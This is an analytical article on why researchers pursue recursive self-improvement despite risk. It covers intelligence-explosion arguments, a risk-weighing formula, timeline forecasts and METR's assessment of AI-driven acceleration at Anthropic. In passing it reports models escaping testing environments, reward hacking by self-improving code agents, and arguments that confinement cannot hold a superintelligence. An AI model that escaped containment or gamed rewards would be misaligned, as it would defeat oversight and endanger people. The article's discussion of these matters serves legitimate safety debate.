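# Why AI researchers pursue methods that they or their colleagues consider dangerous

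## What a reason to proceed has to show

Some AI researchers work on methods that their colleagues consider dangerous, and some of them agree. The clearest current example is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves AI systems, including its successors, and each improvement helps to produce the next. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, co-founded Recursive Superintelligence to work on it. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune writes that he has lost many nights' sleep over whether to do this work and has decided to do it anyway.

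Others are in a similar position. More than twenty people, including Clune, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reported the paper as a warning that the world is not ready. OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier laboratories (companies that train the most capable AI models). Both are automating more of their own research, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026).

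Researchers who continue despite such worries give several reasons: that the danger is far off, that the method is too weak to be dangerous, that the work makes AI safer, that someone else would do it anyway, or that the outcome is worth the risk. What each reason has to show depends on what the danger is supposed to be. Descriptions of that danger are much older than any system that could cause it.

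### Good's argument

In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the mathematician I. J. Good (1959) wrote that people could set a good enough machine to designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought this would lead to either Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so it was important to give them the aim of serving human beings. Researchers now call this task alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. They distinguish it from capability, which is what a system can do, whether or not anyone wants it done.

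The version that people still quote came six years later, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The argument also requires the better machines to design still better ones, a step that Good left implicit, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out.

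The philosopher David Chalmers later restated the argument in *The Singularity*. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) summarises his version as an induction. If one system can build a slightly more capable one, and every gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design the next system, then enough generations lead to superintelligence. The conclusion depends mostly on the assumption of proportionate gains, and Yampolskiy describes a case in which it fails. A program that speeds up other programs, applied to its own code, might gain 20 per cent on the first pass, 3 per cent on the second, and nothing after a few more.

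Yampolskiy reserves "recursive self-improvement" for software that improves its own ability to improve, and in 2015 he knew of none. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term more widely, including cases where the gains soon taper off. The Los Angeles Times found that some companies count any feedback from AI on model improvement, while others mean AI that does the whole job alone. The wider sense is more useful here because it allows for a researcher who works on recursive self-improvement without expecting runaway growth. The intelligence explosion is a separate hypothesis that recursive self-improvement would compound into very fast growth in capability. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "singularity" for the supposed end state.

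### Why people discussed it as a danger

For decades, AI was too limited for most people to take the idea seriously (TimesLIVE, *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity*, 2026). The writers who did had nothing to build, so they wrote largely about consequences. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing ones. Vinge argued that a machine of the kind Good described would not be anyone's tool, and that human extinction was among the possible results. He did not expect confinement to work, because a mind that thinks a million times faster than its keepers would eventually find a way out. He also doubted built-in rules, because rules strict enough to be effective would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and human competition would favour the rivals.

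A danger on this scale is usually called an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. The Singularity Institute's declared aim was to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, set out its case. The online magazine Foom notes that such concerns were less about self-improvement itself than about what it might bring about.

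Good, who gave the intelligence explosion its name, moved in the same direction. His 1965 paper opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. It adds that this would be the last invention people need ever make, if the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The documentary filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, observes that people who quote Good nearly always leave out both remarks. Barrat also found a biographical note from 1998 in which Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction". Good now thought that international competition made it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

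Large language models made recursive self-improvement more practical, because they can write software and assist in AI research. The machine-learning conference ICLR held a workshop on recursive self-improvement in 2026, and *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 recent papers on AI self-improvement. By November, the pursuit was public enough that the nonprofit Future of Life Institute (2026) published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement*.

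### What "the risk of a method" covers

People who argue about a method's risk can mean an accident with the system itself, misuse of the system, or its contribution to more powerful systems later.

Accidents are the most familiar danger. Clune works on open-ended algorithms, which keep generating new problems and solutions instead of solving one fixed task. He says they carry unique risks because they are creative and can surprise people. Accidents already happen with ordinary models. TimesLIVE reports that models in development at OpenAI and other laboratories escaped their testing environments in 2026.

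Misuse requires a person with bad intentions and a system that works as designed. Rainbow Teaming, one of the methods that Clune cites as a contribution to safety, automatically searches for weaknesses in AI models. Developers can patch the weaknesses it finds, but an attacker could also exploit them.

A method can also be harmless when its inventor uses it and still supply an idea that a frontier laboratory later develops with far more computing power. John Thickstun of Cornell University told the Los Angeles Times that researchers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. Precautions against accidents do little about this, because anyone can read the paper describing a misbehaving program, even if a sealed test environment may contain the program itself. Most of the dispute over recursive self-improvement is about this contribution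 to later systems, which is the hardest of the three to judge because any harm would come through other people's work, perhaps years later.

### A formula for comparing the reasons

The formula below is this reference's own device, and its numbers are illustrative. It gives the net value of a researcher's work on a method:

net value = B + S − L × c × p × q

- B is the benefit of the work.
- S is the danger that the work removes through any gain in safety.
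- L is the size of the loss if things go badly.
- c is the researcher's marginal contribution: the part of the danger that exists only because this particular researcher did the work.
- p is the chance that the method becomes powerful enough to do severe harm.
- q is the chance that safeguards are not ready when it does.

B, S and L are in the same arbitrary unit, and c, p and q are fractions between 0 and 1. A result above zero favours going ahead, and one below zero favours stopping.

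Suppose a researcher expects a benefit of 0.5 and no gain in safety, and sets L at 1,000, c at 0.01, p at 0.2 and q at 0.5. Multiplying p by q gives a one-in-ten chance that the method leads to disaster, whoever develops it. Some people inside the laboratories estimate risks of that order. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to TimesLIVE, though he was speaking of AI in general, not one method. The expected loss from the whole field's work on the method is 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 100. The researcher's share is a hundredth of that, or 1. Subtracting it from the benefit of 0.5 gives a net value of −0.5, so the work should stop.

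Changing one estimate reverses the answer:

| Estimate changed | Expected loss | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | −0.5 |
| p from 0.2 to 0.05 | 0.25 | +0.25 |
| q from 0.5 to 0.1 | 0.2 | +0.3 |
| c from 0.01 to 0.001 | 0.1 | +0.4 |
| L from 1,000 to 100 | 0.1 | +0.4 |
| S from 0 to 0.6 | 1 | +0.1 |

The changes can be smaller than these. Halving any one of L, c, p and q brings the net value to zero, and any larger cut makes it positive. Cutting all four by a fifth lowers the expected loss to about 0.41, which also makes the net value positive. A researcher who is slightly optimistic about all four estimates can therefore reach the same conclusion as one who is very optimistic about a single estimate, and may not notice the optimism.

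A very small change is enough to produce the safety gain of 0.6, which exceeds the benefit of 0.5. If the work lowers q for the whole field from 0.5 to 0.497, the field's expected loss falls from 100 to 99.4. A claim to improve safety can strengthen the argument so much because the researcher counts only a hundredth of the danger as their own but takes credit for reducing the danger across the whole field.

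### Which estimate each reason changes

An argument from timing concerns q. Having more time before a disaster helps if safeguards arrive first, but it does not by itself make the disaster smaller. Someone who says that the danger is far off therefore has to show that people will use the time to prepare. Forecasts of high-level machine intelligence, the survey term for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, help estimate how much time there is but provide little evidence about how people will use it.

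The claim that a method is too weak concerns p. "It is early days" can mean either this claim or the one about timing, and the two need different evidence. p depends on what the method may become after other people have improved it, which a poor result today only partly settles. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists objections from critics of the intelligence explosion, who doubt its assumptions about growth and point to shortages of computing power and limits on how far a system can improve itself. These are all reasons for a lower p.

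Clune argues that self-improving systems can find and patch the flaws of other AI models, which is a claim about S. In the example, the gain has to exceed 0.5 to change the answer. A researcher also cannot credit all of the gain to the dangerous project if a less dangerous one could produce the same gain.

The argument from inevitability is about c. Vinge made an early version of it when he wrote that "forbidding such things merely assures that someone else will get them first". Clune also believes that humanity will inevitably make self-improving AI. But c is small only if someone else would have built a similarly dangerous system at about the same time. If that system would have come five years later, the first researcher has taken away five years in which others could have built safeguards.

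The sizes people assign to L and B depend on their values. Clune hopes that superintelligence will cure all diseases and create abundance, which would make B very large. People who hold the succession view think it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence. They would assign a small L to an outcome that others consider the worst possible, and no experiment will settle that disagreement.

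### Limits of the formula

The terms depend on one another, which the table obscures by changing them one at a time. If someone else would do the work anyway, most of its benefit would also arrive anyway. If c is cut to 0.001 and B is cut in the same proportion, to 0.05, the net value is −0.05, so the answer no longer reverses. A method too weak to do severe harm may also be too weak to cure diseases, so a lower p can mean a lower B. Safety research can make a system reliable enough for people to build on, which raises both S and p.

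Nobody has measured these quantities either. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held an expert workshop on automated AI research in July 2025. CSET reports that the experts disagreed on whether progress was more likely to accelerate or to plateau, and that new data may not settle the question because the two sides start from different assumptions about how research works. Existing estimates mostly concern speed. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that the evaluation organisation METR attributed 80 per cent of a recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI assistance, "with substantial uncertainty". That figure is not a close measure of p, and it is a worse measure of q. The example also depends on differences far too small to detect. An expected loss of 1 is equivalent to raising q for the whole field from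 0.5 to 0.505, and the safety gain that, together with the benefit, outweighs this loss lowers q to 0.497.

Multiplying a loss by its probability is a choice about how to weigh risk. The formula treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 1,000 as equal to a certain loss of 1, and many people would reject that equivalence if losing 1,000 meant losing everyone alive. It also adds up gains and losses without regard to who gains, who loses, or whether the people at risk agreed to it.

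For these reasons the formula is more useful for locating a disagreement than for deciding whether a project should go ahead. It also describes one person's decision, while in practice many researchers make their own estimates and any of them can proceed. Well-meaning researchers will then take a risky step too often, because the most optimistic one can act alone. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse.

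## The danger lies in the future

When researchers describe self-improving AI as an early-stage field, they are often explaining why they see no need to hold back. They predict that dangerous capabilities are a long way off and conclude that safety work can wait until those capabilities are closer. Even if the prediction is right, waiting could be a mistake, because people may need more time to prepare for a danger than they will have once they can see it coming.

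### How much warning is enough

Researchers who wait for a warning before building safeguards may finish too late, however distant the danger is. Suppose that a method will become dangerous in 20 years, that adequate safeguards take ten years to build, and that researchers will recognise the danger three years before it arrives. If they start building then, they will finish seven years late. If the danger is 40 years away and the other two numbers stay the same, they will still finish seven years late. Waiting works only if researchers recognise the danger early enough to finish the safeguards before it arrives.

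If the danger is 20 years away and preparing for it takes ten years, researchers could wait ten years to start and still finish in time. But they would have to trust the forecast to be accurate to within a few years, and AI forecasts have not been that accurate.

There is also a reasonable case for doing some safety work later, since early work may be aimed at the wrong kind of machine. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said in 2018 that the control problem needed a lot more research because the field had only just reached systems that could do anything interesting (quoted in AI Impacts' *Views of prominent AI developers on risk from AI*). Some experiments can't be done until the systems they study exist. That is a reason to schedule those experiments later, but not to build the systems sooner. Researchers who work on self-improvement are also trying to end the early stage, so the more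 they succeed, the less true it is that AI is still at an early stage.

### Mars, an asteroid and a doorknob

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, compared worrying about evil superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Overpopulation is a danger that can wait because it builds up slowly, is easy to measure, and would give settlers generations to respond. The comparison holds only if AI would also give plenty of visible warning, which is the point in dispute.

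Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, answered in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a closer comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without working out what anyone would breathe. Settlers would need air on the day they landed, so that preparation would have to come first. Russell also asked whether people who detected an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069 would say it was too soon to worry. The asteroid comparison illustrates the need for time to prepare, but it overstates his case in one respect, because nobody can predict the course of AI the way astronomers can calculate an orbit.

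Ng's view that the danger was far off was not unusual, even among people who worried about it. *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (Krakovna, 2015) summarises what the blogger Scott Alexander found when he collected statements by prominent AI researchers that year. He found that the sceptics kept repeating that human-level intelligence was nowhere near, and he reported that the leaders of the AI risk movement agreed. Both groups also thought that a few bright people should start on the preliminary problems, so believing that the danger was far off did not have to mean postponing work on safety.

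Three years later, Gary Marcus of New York University said he would not put the chance of an AI control problem with recursive improvement at zero, but he thought it was pretty unlikely to happen "anytime soon." He cited a recent video of robots opening doorknobs as a sign of where development stood. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal said the same year that such scenarios were incompatible with how people then built AI. Both men signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training very large AI systems. By then, Geoffrey Hinton had also come to expect smarter-than-human machines fairly soon.

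Marcus's signature is weaker evidence of a changed forecast than it looks. In 2018 he was already worried that people were giving machines more power without knowing how to solve the security problems, and he could support a pause for that reason without expecting machines to improve themselves. Bengio's case fits the argument better because he had limited his reassurance to the methods of the day ("right now"), and those methods changed within five years. AI Impacts warns that its choice of people and quotations has a strong selection bias.

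### The workshop in Rio de Janeiro

By 2026 researchers were planning work around the forecast, which had earlier appeared in interviews. ICLR held a workshop on recursive self-improvement in Rio de Janeiro on 26 April. The organisers had told the conference that they expected more than 500 people. The magazine Foom looked at their proposal and website before the event and found little mention of safety.

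David Krueger of the University of Montreal told the magazine that the research was "unconscionable". He said people were treating it like some random, arcane maths problem, which showed him how unserious the field was about its effect on society. Mingchen Zhuge of King Abdullah University of Science and Technology, the workshop's main contact, agreed by email that the organisers could make the safety emphasis clearer, since nobody wants a stronger AI to go out of control. "But at the moment, we see RSI as being at an early stage", he wrote, adding that the organisers wanted to encourage a broad range of methods for improving skills and that safety research would be very welcome.

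Zhuge gave the early stage as the reason for a programme that put skills first. That has much the same effect on what people work on as saying that safety should wait, though he did not say so. Calling the stage early is also hard to reconcile with how the organisers advertised the event. On the workshop's website, the ICLR organisers wrote that recursive self-improvement "is no longer a speculative vision" and was becoming a concrete systems problem. In their abstract on ICLR's site, they describe it as moving from thought experiments to deployed systems, with language-model agents that already rewrite their own code or prompts. Perhaps he meant by "early" that the methods were still crude, which is compatible with deployment. In that case, the systems already in use still need safeguards suited to them, however far off an intelligence explosion may be.

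The two descriptions of the workshop also treat safety differently. The abstract has five headings, such as what changes inside a system and how to show that it improved. None of the five is safety, although the abstract does mention governing self-improvement loops and auditable deployment. In June 2026 the website had six headings, including "alignment, security, and safety", which the organisers may have added in response to the criticism. Their examples under that heading are long-term stability and the risk of regression, which mostly concern whether a system keeps working, whereas Krueger worries about systems that work very well.

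ICLR's *Accepted Papers* lists the 110 papers that researchers brought to Rio. Judging by the titles, three are plainly about safety. One concerns reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task) in self-improving code agents, another proposes alignment safeguards for recursive self-improvement, and the third stress-tests language models against tampering. Adding three papers on making models forget what they have learned and one on social bias brings the total to seven, or about 6 per cent. None of the seven is among the 21 papers that the organisers chose as spotlights. Titles can mislead, and some of the papers on checking a system's output may also matter for safety.

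The same list also counts against Krueger's blanket condemnation. It includes papers on database queries, recommender systems, power scheduling and teaching four-legged robots to move, which are hard to see as steps towards human extinction. Other work was much closer to what he fears. One of the four oral papers, listed in ICLR's *Oral Session II* (2026), examines whether language-model agents can automate post-training, the later stage of building a language model, which AI companies now do with large human teams. The organisers included people from ByteDance, Tencent and Meta, and Tencent and Meta sponsored the event, so a useful method could easily have reached these companies.

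The conference could have considered the danger of the workshop's subject when it selected proposals, but it does not appear to have done so. ICLR (2026) received 135 valid workshop proposals and accepted 40, as many as it had rooms for. Its stated requirements for proposals cover matters such as conflicts of interest, limits on participation, planning for in-person attendance and the use of language models, but they do not include the danger of the subject.

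Krueger has since made clear that more safety papers would not satisfy him. In an interview reported in *David Krueger on AI*, from Chicago's Morning Answer, he called self-improvement an incredibly dangerous thing that no one should be doing. He noted that many researchers expect a fully automated process to go from roughly current AI to vastly superhuman AI in weeks or months. If they are right, the field could be at an early stage for years and then have almost no time between the first clear warning and disaster. That speed depends on whether self-improvement compounds, which is a separate dispute. But Zhuge's reply depends on how that dispute is resolved, because being at an "early" stage is reassuring only if later progress is slow.

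### Researchers who expect it soon

Many researchers who expect self-improving AI soon continue to work on it, so distance is not their main reason for going ahead. *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026), an article for the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, reports that Jeff Clune, who gave one of the workshop's invited talks, puts the chance of a self-improving AI at about 10 per cent within two years and 50 per cent within five. He compares the field to AI image generation before 2016, which produced poor pictures until a few years of refinement made them startlingly realistic. His company, Recursive Superintelligence, raised more than 650 million dollars within a few months. Jack Clark of Anthropic expects self-improving AI sooner. According to Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, he estimates a 60 per cent chance that, by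 the end of 2028, an AI system will be able to create its own successor with no human involvement.

Clune's two numbers are enough to estimate the risk of delay. Suppose that the necessary safeguards take two years to build and must be ready when self-improving AI arrives. If the work starts now, there is a 10 per cent chance that it finishes too late. If it starts in three years, that chance rises to 50 per cent. Yet on Clune's forecast, self-improving AI would probably still not exist when the delayed work began. A researcher who saw no such system in three years' time could conclude that waiting had been sensible, even though the delay had increased the risk of finishing too late fivefold.

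Clune defends his work by pointing to its benefits, the belief that someone will build the technology anyway and the hope of making it safer, rather than by arguing that the danger is far off. But his plans include a milder form of that timing argument. He writes that his company will prioritise safety and scale its efforts "as needed" as the technology becomes more powerful. Schlak found something similar in an OpenAI advertisement for a specialist in preventing risks from self-improving systems, who must be able to call in colleagues at short notice because the company "may need to scale rapidly". Increasing safety efforts as the danger grows is sensible if someone can tell when it has grown and if extra people can solve the problem quickly. New staff can watch more logs within weeks, but it is much less clear that they can solve an open research problem in that time.

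### How the forecasts have moved

AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed researchers who publish at leading machine-learning conferences. It asks them when the chance of high-level machine intelligence will reach 50%, assuming that scientific work continues without major disruption.

| Survey | Median date | Years away at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |

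The median forecast date hardly changed for six years. It then moved 13 years closer between two surveys a little over a year apart, one before the release of ChatGPT and one after. Anyone who had planned 38 years of safety work around the 2022 median would have had 24 years left by the new median.

These medians are rough estimates. In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, as opposed to every task. The median answer was 2116, 69 years later than the median for tasks. Occupations are made of tasks, so the gap suggests that many respondents did not have a settled view. The survey is better evidence that expert forecasts can shift suddenly than that any particular year is right.

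Forecasts about AI research itself have a shorter record. Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, asked eight researchers how their own work would change over the next five years. Two expected AI agents to write code and run experiments from plain-language instructions, which could automate half or more of the researchers' work. Two expected only a modest effect, and the other four fell in between. One participant considered a productivity gain of 20 to 50 per cent an extremely optimistic upper limit.

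Two years later, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* takes the figure from a report by METR, which gathered it through interviews and informal polls. People are poor judges of their own speed, and Anthropic is not a typical workplace, so the real gain may be far smaller. It would have to be at most an eighth of the reported figure to fall within the limit that Owen's participant set for 2029.

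People who follow the subject closely were surprised too. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, whereas METR's estimate was about 2 times.

The fast forecasts may still be wrong. METR's estimate is based on benchmark scores and applies to well-specified tasks, and a system could do very well on such tasks long before it could set its own research agenda. Forecasters can therefore underestimate progress on benchmarks and still be right that self-improving AI is a long way off.

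Some of the doubters have worked on the methods themselves. Zitong Yang wrote his doctoral dissertation at Stanford on self-improving AI and was about to join OpenAI when Schlak spoke to him. He pointed out that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and AI is not yet good at judging its own results. If a system cannot tell a good change from a bad one, the process may stop after the first round. Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard distrusts precise dates in either direction. He said in the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026) that anyone with a firm timetable seemed "deluded or selling something", but added that some of the most aggressive predictions of 10 or 15 years ago had come true.

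Some companies have a financial interest in promoting short timelines. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic commissioned METR's report and was about to offer its shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of 1.4 trillion dollars. A company in that position gains from appearing to make rapid progress. But the slow forecasts do not justify the advice to wait. If the median date in the 2023 survey is right, 21 years remain, and whether that is enough depends on how long the safeguards take.

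### How much of AI research AI already does

According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic says its model Claude wrote more than four-fifths of the company's code in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before the company launched its coding agent in February 2025. Writing code is only part of research, and Schlak reports that Anthropic's developers still have to check Claude's code line by line because too often it does not work. But the researchers Owen interviewed spent more time coding and debugging than planning, and they expected automating such work to speed up AI research substantially.

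METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on an 11-week investigation with access to the company's internal data and staff. METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that the acceleration was mostly due to AI. It also found that human researchers remained in control and used the models mainly as assistants, but saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

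A twofold gain in progress is much smaller than the twelvefold gain in productivity the staff reported. Either they overestimated their gains or they saved time on work that had not been holding up progress.

Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, describes two objections critics made to the estimate. They said that the published report lacked empirical rigour, partly because Anthropic had removed so much from it, and that Anthropic's growth seemed to come from spending on computing power that was growing even faster. METR had addressed part of the second objection, saying it was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. But companies also spend on computing power to run experiments and AI agents, so the critics and METR may be talking about different quantities.

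There is less evidence about laboratories other than Anthropic. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found that several frontier laboratories report that AI generates most of their new code, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. On that evidence, the danger Krueger describes is still ahead. Sarma and colleagues add that no laboratory systematically reports how much of its research AI does, or how much of the improvement in its models comes from ideas generated by AI.

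### Whether anyone would see it coming

Anthropic has tried harder than most companies to define a warning in advance. Its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that overall progress must be going, or be about to go, twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that AI must plausibly be the cause. In early November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. After reading the policy alongside METR's report, Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

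In May, METR (2026) reviewed the discussion of automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its model, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also thought the argument left out the chance of a substantial acceleration before full automation.

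METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low. But the reviewers thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. The review was published on 5 November, almost four months later.

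Someone who favours waiting could take comfort from this, since the threshold is meant to come early and outside reviewers judged the actual risk to be low. But even those reviewers, who had extraordinary access, could say only that a crossing was plausible. People without that access had much less evidence. According to Zvi, anyone who looked only at the models Anthropic had released could still argue that the rate of progress had barely changed, apart from one jump. The acceleration became clear only with the unreleased models' scores.

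Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the decision in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what was driving the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. If he is right, companies will often have good reason to withhold the most persuasive evidence that danger is close.

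How quickly people could act on even a clear warning depends on the safeguard they need. Some safeguards are quick, such as patching a known flaw or restricting who can use a model. Others depend on understanding that researchers do not yet have. Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that there are still no clear frameworks even for thinking about the likely outcomes of recursive self-improvement. Anyone who waited for the first warning before trying to develop that understanding would have no good estimate of how long it would take.

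## The method is too weak to be dangerous

Some researchers say their method will never become capable enough to be dangerous. This is a stronger claim than saying the danger is far off, because if it is true, there is nothing to prepare for. In the formula, it lowers p, the chance that the method becomes powerful enough to do severe harm. To support the claim, a researcher has to identify a limit on the method and show that other people's improvements won't remove it.

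Researchers have argued that their methods are too weak to be dangerous because language models as a whole are limited, because the self-improvement loop is missing a part, because the experiment was small, or because the work is theoretical.

### Language models as a dead end

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who used to lead AI research at Meta, thinks the industry has chosen the wrong kind of system. He says the hope that language models will reach human-level intelligence, which has attracted hundreds of billions in investment, rests on "complete BS" (Brown University, 2026). *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (Unsupervised Learning, 2026) summarises his argument that language models cannot predict the consequences of their actions, plan or represent the messy physical world. He wants to build world models, which would learn from video, audio and other sensor data.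 A world model predicts what will follow from an action, so a system could compare several actions before choosing one.

LeCun grants that language models can write code and pass the bar exam. According to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, he calls them useless for real signals such as industrial video and points to the lack of domestic robots. But self-improving software consists of code, so failing to load a dishwasher is weak evidence that a model can't improve a training program. Even a language model that never reaches human level might help researchers find a design that does.

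A system's limits can also make it dangerous. Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026), a summary of an interview in Davos, reports that LeCun called agents built on language models "a recipe for disaster". If these agents really cannot foresee the effects of their actions, that is a reason to keep them away from anything important.

His scepticism does not extend to his own research either. *The entire industry is digging the same trench* (Knees and Holtermann, 2026) reports that his company, AMI Labs, raised 890 million euros in its first round. The company aims to build world models for robots and industry that can do what language models cannot. Someone who joined AMI Labs because they think language models are a dead end would need a different reason to think world models are safe.

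### Chollet's case against an explosion

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, accepts that systems can improve themselves but denies that this leads to an intelligence explosion. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes a summary of Chollet's 2017 essay, which describes the brain as one piece of a system that also includes the body, the environment, other people and culture. He thinks the environment is currently the bottleneck, so a better brain would gain little by itself. Mind Matters (2018) quotes another argument from the essay, that none of the billions of human brains has designed an intelligence greater than its own.

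*A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute), answers Chollet's essay point by point. His argument about brains looks like the weakest part of the essay. It concerns one person working alone for one lifetime, whereas an AI company can run many copies of a system that draws on most of what people have written down. Chollet himself holds that human intelligence resides largely in civilisation, which makes a lone brain a poor test case.

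A better argument is that bottlenecks slow progress. In the AI Podcast episode *François Chollet*, Chollet says that no system exists in isolation, so improving one part turns another part into the bottleneck. His example is science, where progress has not been exponential. This plausibly explains why growth might stay slow, but slow growth can still reach a dangerous level. The argument is therefore a stronger reason to think safeguards will be ready in time than to think the danger will never arrive.

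In 2026 he also made a testable claim, telling Fast Company Middle East that current models depend on memorisation and are "lost" in ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games without instructions, because each game is new to them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test that March, the best model scored about half a per cent. The foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that by September a newer model had scored 62.7 per cent on the foundation's standard set-up, and 99.9 per cent with context-management features that OpenAI had designed.

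Chollet could reply that developers had prepared their models for this kind of game. The researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* that companies treat popular benchmarks as training goals and pay for new data that looks almost identical to the test. The theory about memorisation could then still be correct, but that would not justify having relied on the low score as evidence of a lasting limit.

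### Whether self-improvement compounds

Economists have tried to measure bottlenecks of the kind Chollet describes. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if outside inputs, such as human researchers and training compute, stopped growing. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 per cent change in another. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

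return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to better algorithms > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency rises when it takes less computing power to train a model to a given level. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple each year, which makes the return 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, and estimate the last term at 6.5 from how scores rise with training compute. The middle term then has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, which means each extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by about 15 per cent.

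Nobody has directly measured how much engineers gain from each additional point in a model's score, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not found a clear gain for engineers from using AI. More recently, Anthropic staff reported a fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate, and they conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration.

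The conclusion depends heavily on the assumed speed of algorithmic progress. The paper lists several other estimates, and putting them into the same formula gives these thresholds:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Research gain needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 42% |
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times (the paper's assumption) | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 7% |

At tenfold growth, a gain of 9 per cent per point would be enough. The lower growth estimates cover only the first stage of training, while the tenfold figure covers the whole process. The table also assumes that research effort triples each year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference (running models to write code) had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is more than tripling each year, the thresholds are higher.

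The 9 per cent is also an average since early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues think the figure is rising. In a note for METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. The estimate therefore supports the claim that runaway self-improvement is not happening now, but gives little support to the claim that it never will.

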